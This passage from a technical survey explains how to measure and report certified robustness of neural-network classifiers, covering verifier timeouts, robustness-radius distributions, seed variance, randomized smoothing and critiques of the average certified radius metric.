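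The mean still limits what the certified accuracy can be. Let m be the mean, R the largest possible radius and p the share of images with a radius of at least r. The previous section's argument gives a lower limit on p. There is also an upper limit, because those images alone contribute at least pr to the mean, so m ≥ pr. Together, the limits are

(m − r)/(R − r) ≤ p ≤ m/r.

For a mean of 0.10 and a maximum of 0.82, the limits are as follows.

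| Radius r | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 20% |

The lower limit is above 0% only when r is smaller than the mean, and the upper limit is below 100% only when r is larger. So at any one radius, the mean limits the certified accuracy from at most one side.

### Undecided images

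A loose verifier lowers certified accuracy just as it lowers certified radii. In an example from *Cascading Robustness Verification*, one verifier certified 14% of the images for an MNIST network, another certified 22%, and the two together certified 36%. Because the combined figure equals the sum of the other two, the verifiers apparently certified no image in common. At most 48% of the images could be robust, so the first verifier alone would have given a certified accuracy of 14% when the true share of robust images was between 36% and 48%.

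Complete verifiers also leave images undecided when they run out of time. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained with recent certified training methods. α,β-CROWN checked each network on 10,000 test images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. If the certificates are valid, the true share of robust images lies between the certified share and that share plus the timed-out share.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Timeouts | Range for the true share |
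|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide 7-layer | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7-layer | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide 7-layer | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.6–35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7-layer | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.8–30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide 7-layer | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.4–32.4% |

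The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so the results don't show whether the wider network is more or less robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the narrower network leads by almost 6 points in certified accuracy. But if the same share of timeouts were safe for both networks, and that share exceeded 74%, the wider one would be more robust. The narrower network is still the better choice for someone who needs a proof within 1,000 seconds.

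A radius curve requires testing the same network at several values of ε. The CIFAR-10 rows for 2/255 and 8/255 come from different networks, so they don't form a curve. Training for the larger radius reduced ordinary accuracy by about 27 points.

### Why competition scores are not certified accuracy

The share of problems that a tool solves in the verification competition does not estimate the networks' certified accuracy, because the problems are chosen to compare verifiers. Images that every tool certifies immediately don't help with that comparison. For a set of vision transformer problems on CIFAR-10, the designers removed images on which a strong attack succeeded and images that a fast CROWN-like method could verify, then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they removed the images that CROWN could verify but kept some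 with known adversarial examples, which made up about 18% of the problems.

Suppose CROWN certifies 50% of a test set, attacks succeed on 30%, and the benchmark comes from the other 20%. If a tool proves 30% of the benchmark problems, the network's certified accuracy is 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 56%. The benchmark score is only 30% because the benchmark excludes the easy inputs that CROWN already certifies.

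The competition also used the six networks in the table above for a benchmark of 60 problems. The designer sorted the test images into groups by how long α,β-CROWN had taken and drew ten images per network, three of them timeouts. Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but were only 5% of the original 60,000 checks. Weighting each group by its size would correct for this, but the estimate would be very imprecise with only two or three images per group.

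### The distributions of twelve MNIST networks

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) used a complete verifier to measure whole distributions of safe radii. They took 12 fully connected ReLU networks from earlier studies, all with ordinary training on MNIST. For each network, they searched for the largest safe ℓ∞ radius around each correctly classified image among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. This gave 2,301 network-image pairs.

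The search covered 200 values of ε, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. It resembled bisection but tested two values at once. If the larger value passed or the smaller one failed, the program could stop the other test because its result was already determined. Each test had a one-hour limit, and the search needed about 12 tests per image on the training images. Compared with testing one value at a time, it reduced the average waiting time from about 2.7 to 1.9 hours per image but used 25% more processor time.

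A timeout or other failure in only 61 of the 2,301 pairs left a gap between the largest value proved safe and the smallest with an adversarial example. The radii for the other pairs are exact to within one grid step.

The networks' ranking depended heavily on ε. The table compares two of them on the training images, using the names from the study.

| Network | Smallest radius | Mean radius | Safe at ε = 0.012 | Safe at ε = 0.04 |
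|---|---|---|---|---|
| net | 0.013 | 0.042 | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 93% | 66% |

At a radius of 0.012, which other studies often use, "net" is the safer network, but at 0.04 it is 17 points behind relu_4_1024. The mean bound is higher for relu_4_1024 and the minimum is higher for "net", and the curves show that these two results are consistent.

The fragile images also differed between networks. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by radius for each network and calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings. The correlation averaged 0.55 on the training images and 0.39 on the test images, and was only 0.13 for one pair of networks. Two networks with nearly the same distribution of radii can therefore have their small radii on different images.

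### Log-normal radii

A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm is normally distributed, which gives it a long tail of large values. Bosman and colleagues compared each network's radii with a fitted log-normal distribution using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves. At the 5% level, the test did not reject the log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 networks.

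That is weaker than evidence that the radii are log-normal. With about 100 images, the test can miss moderate deviations, and it also rejects too rarely if the fitted parameters come from the same images. Bosman and colleagues examined 400 more training images for five of the networks. The new distributions closely matched the old ones, but the log-normal fit no longer passed the test. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples and for radii on a grid, but the larger sample may instead have exposed real deviations. The log-normal distribution seems to summarize the middle of these curves well, but 100 images include too few very small radii to check its lower end, where the most fragile inputs lie.

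If certified radii follow a log-normal distribution, most inputs have a radius below the mean. When the logarithm of the radius has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median radius is e^μ and the mean radius is e^(μ + σ²/2). The share of inputs with a radius below the mean is Φ(σ/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 1, this share is about 69%, the mean is 1.65 times the median, and one input in twenty has a radius below 12% of the mean.

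The MNIST networks were less skewed. The means and standard deviations that Bosman and colleagues give for five networks imply values of σ between about 0.4 and 0.65. If the fit is right, 58% to 63% of the images have a radius below the mean. For these networks, the mean describes a typical image fairly well, but not a fragile one.

### Training images and test images

The same test found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks. Bosman and colleagues conclude that the distributions also hold for images the network has not seen, and that a moderate number of images is therefore enough to describe a network's robustness.

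Small differences could still exist. The mean radius was lower on the test images for ten networks and equal for the other two. For "net", it was 0.038 instead of 0.042. These results aren't independent, because every network used the same 200 images, and these test images may be a little harder. But the pattern is a reason to measure radii on test images when they are available.

### Where the distributions become too uncertain

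Bosman and colleagues also studied adversarial training and two harder datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs). On MNIST, adversarial training shifted the curves toward larger radii. For relu_4_1024, the mean radius on the test images rose from 0.073 to 0.223 with one method and 0.290 with another. After adversarial training, most of the distributions were no longer log-normal.

The experiments on the harder datasets used α,β-CROWN with steps of 1/255 and a one-hour limit per test. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier could not settle any value of ε for 30% of the images with ordinary training and 62% with the stronger adversarial training. For the traffic-sign networks, few images had no result at all, but timeouts left wide gaps. In one adversarially trained traffic-sign network, 85% of the images had an unresolved range of ε next to the boundary, and the average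 gap was 0.029, or about 7/255.

Such results give a lower curve from the certified radii and an upper curve from the perturbation sizes at which the verifier found adversarial examples. The true curve lies between them. Where the two are far apart, neither gives the shape of the true distribution. Bosman and colleagues excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from most of their analysis. They did not replace the unsolved images with easier ones, because that would bias the distribution toward images that are easy to verify.

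### The case for and against a fixed ε

Bosman and colleagues object to measuring robustness at a single ε for three reasons. Someone has to choose the value in advance, often without knowing which perturbations matter. The result doesn't show how large a perturbation each input tolerates. And two networks can have the same certified accuracy at ε when one fails just beyond it and the other remains safe at much larger values.

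These objections are strongest when ε is arbitrary. If a specification limits the attacker to 2/255, certified accuracy at 2/255 is the relevant measure, and very large radii on a few images can't offset failures on the rest. It also takes less compute, because each image needs one test instead of about twelve. Testing three or four values of ε is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows the right one.

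A fixed ε can also exaggerate small differences between networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed used in training. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy, then checked the first 100 test images with α,β-CROWN, allowing five minutes per image.

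| ℓ∞ radius | Mean certified share | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Ordinary accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. But near ε = 0.007, the curve falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001 in ε, so if all of a network's radii grow by 0.001, its certified share there rises by roughly 30 points. The 28.9-point spread in certified share could therefore come from a spread of about 0.001 in the radii, or 14% of their size. This fits Le and Cao's finding that networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966. The seeds thus seem to have shifted the whole curve instead of changing the results for a few images at random.

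Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement in each was between 2 and 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. They conclude that such improvements are likely unconvincing. However, they used ordinary training for their own networks, while most of the surveyed papers train networks for certification, which can be much more stable. De Palma repeated certified training six times on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Mean certified accuracy was 64.43% for the new method and 63.51% for the older one, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.25 points each. The 0.9-point improvement was therefore larger than the variation between runs. Le and Cao's request for confidence intervals is still reasonable, because one can't tell from a single run how much the seed matters.

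### Medians, low quantiles and the minimum

Certified accuracy is the share of images certified at a chosen radius. We can instead choose the share and read the corresponding radius from the radius curve, which gives a quantile of the certified radii. The median is the radius where the curve crosses 50%, and the 10% quantile is the radius where it crosses 90%. If k images have a certified radius of at least r, then at least k images have a true radius of at least r. Each quantile of the certified radii is therefore a lower bound on the same quantile of the true radii.

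For model A above, the median is 0.02 and the mean is 0.10. The median does not show how fragile the worse half of the images is, so a security analysis also needs a low quantile. If misclassified images count as zero, low quantiles may be uninformative for inaccurate networks. For example, the narrower CIFAR-10 network for 2/255 misclassifies 16% of the images, so its 10% quantile is zero whatever the verifier proves. Its median is at least 2/255 because it has certificates at that radius for 66% of the images.

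Of these numbers, only the smallest certified radius is a safe perturbation size for every image in the sample. However, it depends on a single image, and adding images can lower it but never raise it. For one network that Bosman and colleagues studied, the minimum was eleven times larger on the test images (0.011) than on the training images (0.001), while the means were nearly the same (0.067 on the test images and 0.072 on the training images).

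### Adversarial frequency and severity

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, proposed two numbers that divide the distribution at a threshold ε. With ρ as the true radius of a randomly drawn input, they are

adversarial frequency φ = P(ρ ≤ ε),

adversarial severity μ = E[ρ | ρ ≤ ε].

Frequency is the share of inputs with an adversarial example within ε, and severity is the average true radius of those inputs. A smaller severity is worse, despite the name, because the adversarial examples are closer. Bastani and colleagues left robust inputs out of the severity because, in their view, extra robustness beyond ε doesn't matter. They consider frequency more important and use severity to distinguish networks with similar frequencies.

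The two numbers together determine the mean of the radii capped at ε. A share φ of the inputs has an average radius of μ, and the others all count as ε, so

capped mean = φμ + (1 − φ)ε.

Bastani and colleagues used a threshold of 20 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. For a CIFAR-10 network, they estimated a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82. After further training on adversarial examples, the frequency was 59.6% and the severity was 3.88. The capped mean rose 10%, from 9.4 to 10.4, but almost as many images had an adversarial example within the threshold. Most of the gain came from adversarial examples being slightly farther away.

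These estimates come from attacks rather than certificates. For each image, Bastani and colleagues searched only the surrounding region in which no ReLU switches on or off, and only for adversarial examples that the network assigns to the class with the second-highest score. The network is linear inside that region, so a linear program finds the nearest such example there. A closer adversarial example may exist, so the estimated radii are upper bounds and the estimated frequency may be too low. On LeNet, an MNIST network, an older attack gave a frequency of 1.32%, while this search gave 7.15%.

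The choice of attack also affected how much a network appeared to improve. When Bastani and colleagues trained LeNet further on adversarial examples from the older attack, the frequency measured with that attack fell from 1.32% to 0.99%. Measured with the new search, it fell only from 7.15% to 6.97%, so the network had mostly learned to resist the attack used in its training.

Certified radii instead give an upper bound on the frequency, since every input without a certificate at ε counts as a possible failure. They do not bound the severity in either direction. Suppose two images have true radii of 2 and 30 and certified radii of 2 and 15, with a threshold of 20. Only the first image has an adversarial example within the threshold, so the true severity is 2. But both certified radii are below 20, so the severity computed from them is their average, 8.5. This is too optimistic even though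 each certificate is correct, because the loose certificate adds a robust image to the average.

"Severity" can also mean the mean true radius. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) defines it as the expected distance to the nearest adversarial example over all inputs, with no threshold.

### From the sample to the population

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that designers usually want to know whether a network is robust in all relevant perturbation balls, not just one. Nobody can formally describe the full set of relevant balls, so researchers estimate robustness across it using the balls around a set of test inputs. If those inputs are a random sample, simple probability shows how strong a conclusion the certified share supports about the full set.

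Suppose a verifier certifies every image in a random sample of n. If the share of certifiable images in the population were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 5% gives the smallest share that the result supports with 95% confidence:

p = 0.05^(1/n).

If a verifier certifies all 10 images in a random sample, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the certifiable share is 74%. The bound rises to 97% for 100 out of 100 images and 99.7% for 1,000 out of 1,000, but no finite sample raises it to 100%. The same reasoning applies when a verifier certifies no images. Melis and colleagues' verifier certified none of ten images for several adversarially trained networks. If those images were a random sample, the certifiable share could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

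If 90 of 100 images pass, the exact 95% interval for the share of the population that would pass is about 82% to 95%. Unlike the intervals for the mean, this interval requires no maximum radius, because each image counts only as a success or a failure. With 10,000 images, the interval around the 66.04% in the table above is about ±0.9 points, while the timeouts leave a range of 6.6 points. Checking more images would therefore hardly reduce the uncertainty about the true share, but longer running times or a better verifier could.

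A researcher who reads several values from a radius curve needs an interval that holds for all of them at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a 95% band around the whole curve with a half-width of √(ln 40 / (2n)), or 13.6 percentage points for 100 images and 1.4 for 10,000. If no radius exceeds M, the area between the curve and either edge of the band is at most M times this half-width, which equals the half-width of Hoeffding's interval for the mean in the previous section.

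Measuring certified accuracy for each class requires much larger samples. An overall certified accuracy of 90% is compatible with 96.7% on nine classes and 30% on a tenth, which could be unacceptable if the tenth class is "stop sign". With ten classes, a sample of 100 images contains about ten per class, so even a perfect result for one class gives a lower confidence bound of only 74%. The traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes, so a sample of that size contains two or three images per class, and three successes out of three give a bound of only 37%.

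All of these calculations require a random sample. De Palma trained a network on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and certified 5.6% of the first 500 test images. In the main evaluation, the same method had a mean certified accuracy of 14.12% over six training runs. The difference is about 8.5 points, but chance would explain only about 3 points in a random sample of 500. The order of the test images is therefore probably related to how hard they are to certify, and an interval calculated from the first 500 would have excluded the main evaluation's result.

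## Randomized smoothing and the average certified radius

The verifiers described so far analyze a network's weights, which becomes harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions, so it can certify networks of any size or design. It turns the original network, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier, which predicts the class that the base classifier is most likely to give when random noise is added to the input.

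Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula for the certified radius that most later work uses. They applied it to full-size ImageNet photographs, which no other kind of certified defense could handle at the time.

### From noisy copies to a radius

The noise is Gaussian. It adds to each input value an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the base classifier assigns a noisy copy to the most likely class. If p is above 1/2, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

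σΦ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed classifier's prediction. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the input by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier, among all those with the same p, loses the most from this move. With an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, they showed that it is one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. This boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original input. After the move, the probability of the original class is

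Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p does at least as well. The bound is also tight in the sense that p alone cannot justify a larger radius, because the base classifier might really have this flat boundary.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and choose the most common class as the candidate.
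2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate class.
3. Use the count to compute a lower confidence bound on p. With a probability of at least 1 − α, this bound does not exceed the true p.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 needs new copies because the copies that selected the class would tend to overstate its probability.

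### The running example with noise

For the two-input network from earlier sections at (1, 0), with σ = 0.5, the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are independent normal variables. It follows that the network assigns about 95.9% of noisy copies the same class as (1, 0). The exact radius from the formula is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.959), or about 0.87.

Estimating p by sampling gives a slightly smaller certified radius. If 95,860 of 100,000 noisy copies receive the original class, the lower bound on p for α = 0.001 is about 0.957, and the certified radius is 0.86. With only 100 copies, 96 of which receive that class, the bound is 0.86 and the radius is 0.54.

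The certified radius of 0.86 exceeds the network's true radius at (1, 0), which is 0.75, because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the network. The network predicts the other class at (0.2, 0), which is 0.8 away from (1, 0). But it assigns the original class to about 60% of the noisy copies of (0.2, 0), so the smoothed classifier's prediction is unchanged. Someone who certifies the smoothed classifier and then deploys the network without noise has no guarantee at a distance of 0.8.

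### How the guarantee differs from a deterministic one

A certificate from CROWN is a valid proof unless the mathematics or code contains a mistake. A smoothing certificate can also be wrong because an unlucky draw of noise pushes the lower bound above p. This happens with probability at most α for each input. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most ten, and there is no way to tell from the results which ones are wrong. Lowering α to 0.0000001 per image gives 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates hold at once, but makes the radii somewhat smaller.

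The failure probability α also limits how one may combine certificates. Running two deterministic verifiers and keeping the larger radius is safe, but doing the same with two runs of the sampling procedure can raise the chance of a false certificate to 2α.

These failures have little effect on a mean over many images. When a certificate fails, its radius is too large by at most 3.81σ, the largest radius the procedure can return at the usual settings. The failures can therefore raise the expected mean by at most 0.001 × 3.81σ, or about 0.004σ.

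A deployed system has to estimate the smoothed prediction by sampling too. Cohen and colleagues use a procedure that takes less computation than certification and abstains when the vote among noisy copies of the image is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain more often by bringing the vote close to a tie, even with a perturbation inside the certified radius.

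### The sampling cap

The largest radius the procedure can certify depends on the number of noisy copies, n. If all the copies receive the same class, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. A base classifier that gives every input the same class has an infinite true radius, but the procedure still returns 3.81σ.

With fewer copies, the cap can largely determine the results. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 copies per input. On one dataset, the median certified radii were 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. These equal the caps for 200 copies and α = 0.001. At least half of the inputs had therefore reached the cap, so σ and the number of copies determined the median, and the true radii could be much larger.

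A larger σ raises the cap on the certified radius but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, accuracy without an attack was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1. With σ = 0.25 they certified 49% of the images at a radius of 0.5, but could not certify any radius above about 0.95. With σ = 1 they certified 12% at a radius of 3. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the average radius grows until σ reaches a value between 0.5 and 1, then declines because heavy noise shrinks the regions in which some classes win the vote.

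The base classifier usually needs training on noisy images as well. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply without this training. The sampling is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

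### Using the second most likely class

The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) assumes the worst about the remaining votes, namely that they all go to one rival. If the most likely class has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, the radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

For p = 0.45 and q = 0.20, this gives 0.36σ, whereas the simpler formula certifies nothing because p is below 1/2. The sampling procedure now needs an upper bound on q as well as a lower bound on p. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier work divided the failure probability α between these two bounds, and they give a counterexample in which this makes the certificate fail with probability greater than α. Dividing α among all the classes is valid but weakens the bounds when there are many classes. Delattre and colleagues reduce this loss by grouping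 unlikely classes.

### Why researchers adopted the average

The radius curves of two smoothed classifiers often cross. In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) noted that two models are hard to compare unless one has higher certified accuracy at every radius, so they also reported the average certified radius (ACR). The ACR is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. It equals the area under the radius curve.

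The training method in the MACER paper, also called MACER, directly increases the certified radii of correctly classified images. The paper compares it with an older method that trains the smoothed classifier on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, MACER classified 81% of the images correctly at radius zero, and the older method classified 74% correctly. At a radius of 0.75, MACER's certified accuracy was 43% and the older method's was 47%. Neither method was better at every radius, but MACER had the higher ACR, at 0.556 compared with 0.538. The ACR ranks the methods by weighting every part of the radius scale equally, which a user may or may not want.

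*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 13 papers published at leading conferences from 2020 to 2024. Ten of them adapted the base model and claimed the best results so far. Eight of these ten reported ACR, and seven did not improve on earlier results at every radius, so the claims of those seven depended on ACR. Sun and colleagues argue that the field should stop using it.

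### A constant classifier can reach any ACR

A classifier that always predicts the same class can provably reach an average certified radius (ACR) above any target value, given enough samples.

The proof is short. With K classes, at least one class accounts for 1/K of the test images or more. A classifier that always predicts this class gets those images right, and all their noisy copies agree. Its ACR is therefore at least

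(σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

where N is the number of samples per image. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the radius grows without limit. (The formula for N printed in the proof has its fraction upside down, but the argument is valid.)

The theorem shows that a high ACR alone doesn't imply a useful classifier. But the radius grows so slowly with N that this is not a practical problem on a balanced dataset with many classes. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.5 and the usual 100,000 samples per image, the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.1 × 3.81 × 0.5, or 0.19. Ordinary training with Gaussian noise gives 0.562. The constant classifier would need about 5 × 10²⁹ samples per image to match that.

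### Small gains on easy images count heavily

The table shows the exact radius for several values of p and how fast the radius grows with p at each value, leaving out sampling error.

| p | Radius | Growth in radius per unit of p |
|---|---|---|
| just above 0.5 | 0 | 2.5σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 5.7σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 38σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 297σ |
| 0.9999 | 3.72σ | about 2,500σ |

When p is below 0.5, the certified radius is zero, and small improvements that leave p below 0.5 add nothing. With 100,000 samples, Sun and colleagues calculate that raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 on another image would add the same amount to the ACR. Training for a high ACR therefore encourages neglecting images with a low p and raising p further on those that are already easy.

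This comparison measures improvement by the change in p. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 means removing nine tenths of the remaining errors under noise, which may be difficult, and Sun and colleagues concede that such gains are no easier to achieve just because they raise ACR more. Someone who cares about perturbation size also has no reason to value the extra 0.7σ of radius less because p changed by only 0.009. The objection is strongest for someone who wants every image to be at least somewhat robust, such as the operator of a face recognition system that might otherwise never learn certain faces.

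### Rankings that depend on the number of samples

Sun and colleagues also show that the number of samples can determine which of two classifiers has the higher ACR. They take a dataset with two equally common classes and set σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always predicts the same class, so it classifies half of the images correctly with p = 1 and misclassifies the rest. The other classifies every image correctly with p = 0.9. The last row below extends their calculation to the usual sample size.

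| Samples per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p = 0.9 on every image | Higher ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 | constant |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 | p = 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 | constant |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 | constant |

With more samples, the useful classifier's ACR approaches its exact radius, which is 1.28 on every image, while the constant classifier's ACR keeps growing. Up to 200 samples, the two ACRs differ by less than 4%, so the reversals are weak evidence about classifiers whose ACRs are far apart. The gap at 100,000 samples is a more serious problem because it is large and occurs at the standard settings. At a radius of 1, the constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 50% and the useful classifier has 100%.

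### Training that ignores hard images

To test whether published methods had favored easy images, Sun and colleagues measured p on CIFAR-10 for several of them. Compared with Gaussian training, which adds noise to the training images, the newer methods had more images with p near 1 and more with p near 0. Sun and colleagues also used average gradient size to compare how strongly images with p above 0.5 and images with p below 0.5 affect the model's weights. The average for the first group was 0.45 times that for the second under Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, and 4.28 times under CAT-RS, the published method with the highest ACR.

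They then changed Gaussian training in three ways that favor easy images:

- **Discarding.** Partway through training, they removed every image whose p was below a threshold. At σ = 0.5 the threshold was 0.4, and 80% of the training images remained.
- **Reweighting.** They showed the network images with a larger estimated radius more often.
- **Harder noise.** For noisy copies that the network classified correctly, they searched for noise of the same length that would make it fail. This gives the network something to learn from images on which random noise almost never causes an error.

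The table shows the certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii for σ = 0.5.

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| Discarding only | 0.627 | 68.4% | 59.4% | 49.5% | 29.0% | 7.0% |
| Discarding and reweighting | 0.672 | 68.5% | 60.1% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 9.3% |
| All three changes | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

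Together, the three changes raised the ACR by 35%, to slightly above CAT-RS's 0.757, and lowered accuracy at radius zero by 9.4 percentage points. Three runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same results. On ImageNet, similar changes reproduced 85% to 97% of the ACR gains that earlier methods had made over Gaussian training.

These results prove that a higher ACR can go along with many more misclassified images. They are weaker evidence that ignoring hard images causes the loss of accuracy. Discarding and reweighting favor easy images most explicitly, yet together they lowered accuracy at radius zero by only 0.2 points and improved certified accuracy at every larger radius. A second run of Gaussian training, the baseline for testing the changes separately, had a lower accuracy at radius zero (65.7%) than either. Accuracy fell to 59.3% only when the harder noise was added. At σ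 = 1, however, discarding alone lowered accuracy at radius zero from 51.5% to 46.8%, so the loss depends on the noise level.

### When the average is a reasonable choice

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made real progress, since the newer methods certify more images at large radii. In the table above, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75 rose from 4.8% to 23.0%. These certificates are valid, and a user who expects large perturbations would want them.

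The ACR is the right summary for someone who values each unit of radius equally, on any image. If the attacker's budget is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.91, the cap on the certified radius at σ = 0.5, then the ACR divided by 1.91 is the expected share of images that are classified correctly and certified at that budget. This share is 40% for the combined method and 29% for Gaussian training.

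Few users face such an attacker. If the perturbation budget is known to be 0.25, Gaussian training is about 3 points better despite its much lower ACR. If most inputs are never attacked, a loss of 9 points at radius zero may outweigh any gain at larger radii.

### The proposed replacements

When papers use the same number of samples and the same α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. This suits a user who first decides which radius matters and then looks for the best model. The table does this for Sun and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results, with σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

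| Radius | Gaussian training | All three changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 59.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 | 13.1% | 29.0% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 20.6% |

By this measure, the method designed to exploit ACR beats Gaussian training at every radius except zero. The two measures therefore disagree less than the title of the critique suggests. Much of the loss at small radii comes from comparing models at a fixed σ, when a user interested in small radii would choose a smaller σ. But the best values come from different models, so a column of the table does not describe any one classifier a user could deploy.

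When the number of samples varies, Sun and colleagues propose publishing the distribution of p over the test images, measured with a large sample. Anyone can then calculate the expected certified accuracy for another sample size or α without running the network again. For example, with σ = 1, 100 samples and α = 0.01, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a p of at least 0.81. Their model reaches this on 31.6% of the images, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy at that radius. The calculation treats the measured p as exact, which is reasonable with 100,000 samples but not with a few hundred.

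One model is better than another on this measure if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has a larger share of images with p above the threshold. Often neither model meets this condition. At σ = 0.5, the combined method has the smallest share for thresholds below 0.75 and does better than the others only at high values of p. For a fixed σ, each p corresponds to one radius, so the distribution of p contains the same ranking information as the radius curve. Using p removes the dependence on sample size, but the curves of different models still cross, which is the problem that led Zhai and colleagues to ACR.

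### How papers have reported results since

The critique appears to have no published reply as of December 2026. At the same conference in 2025, Cullen and colleagues made a related complaint, that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), three of the four researchers who wrote the critique, report their gains separately for each radius, as they had advised in the critique. Their method uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ for each input and a second to predict the class. The certificate holds only where both classifiers are stable, so its radius is the smaller of their two radii. Their failure probabilities add up, so each gets α/2. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was higher than that of earlier methods with variable noise, by 15.6% in relative terms at a radius of 0.5 and by 20.0% at 0.75. The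 method needs about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

Other papers vary in which measures they report. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) reports certified error at chosen radii, and the paper on the Laplace-bridged method gives certified accuracy curves for each σ. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) lists the share of images with any positive radius and the shares classified correctly above several fixed radii. The intrusion detection study reports certified accuracy at two radii and the median radius.

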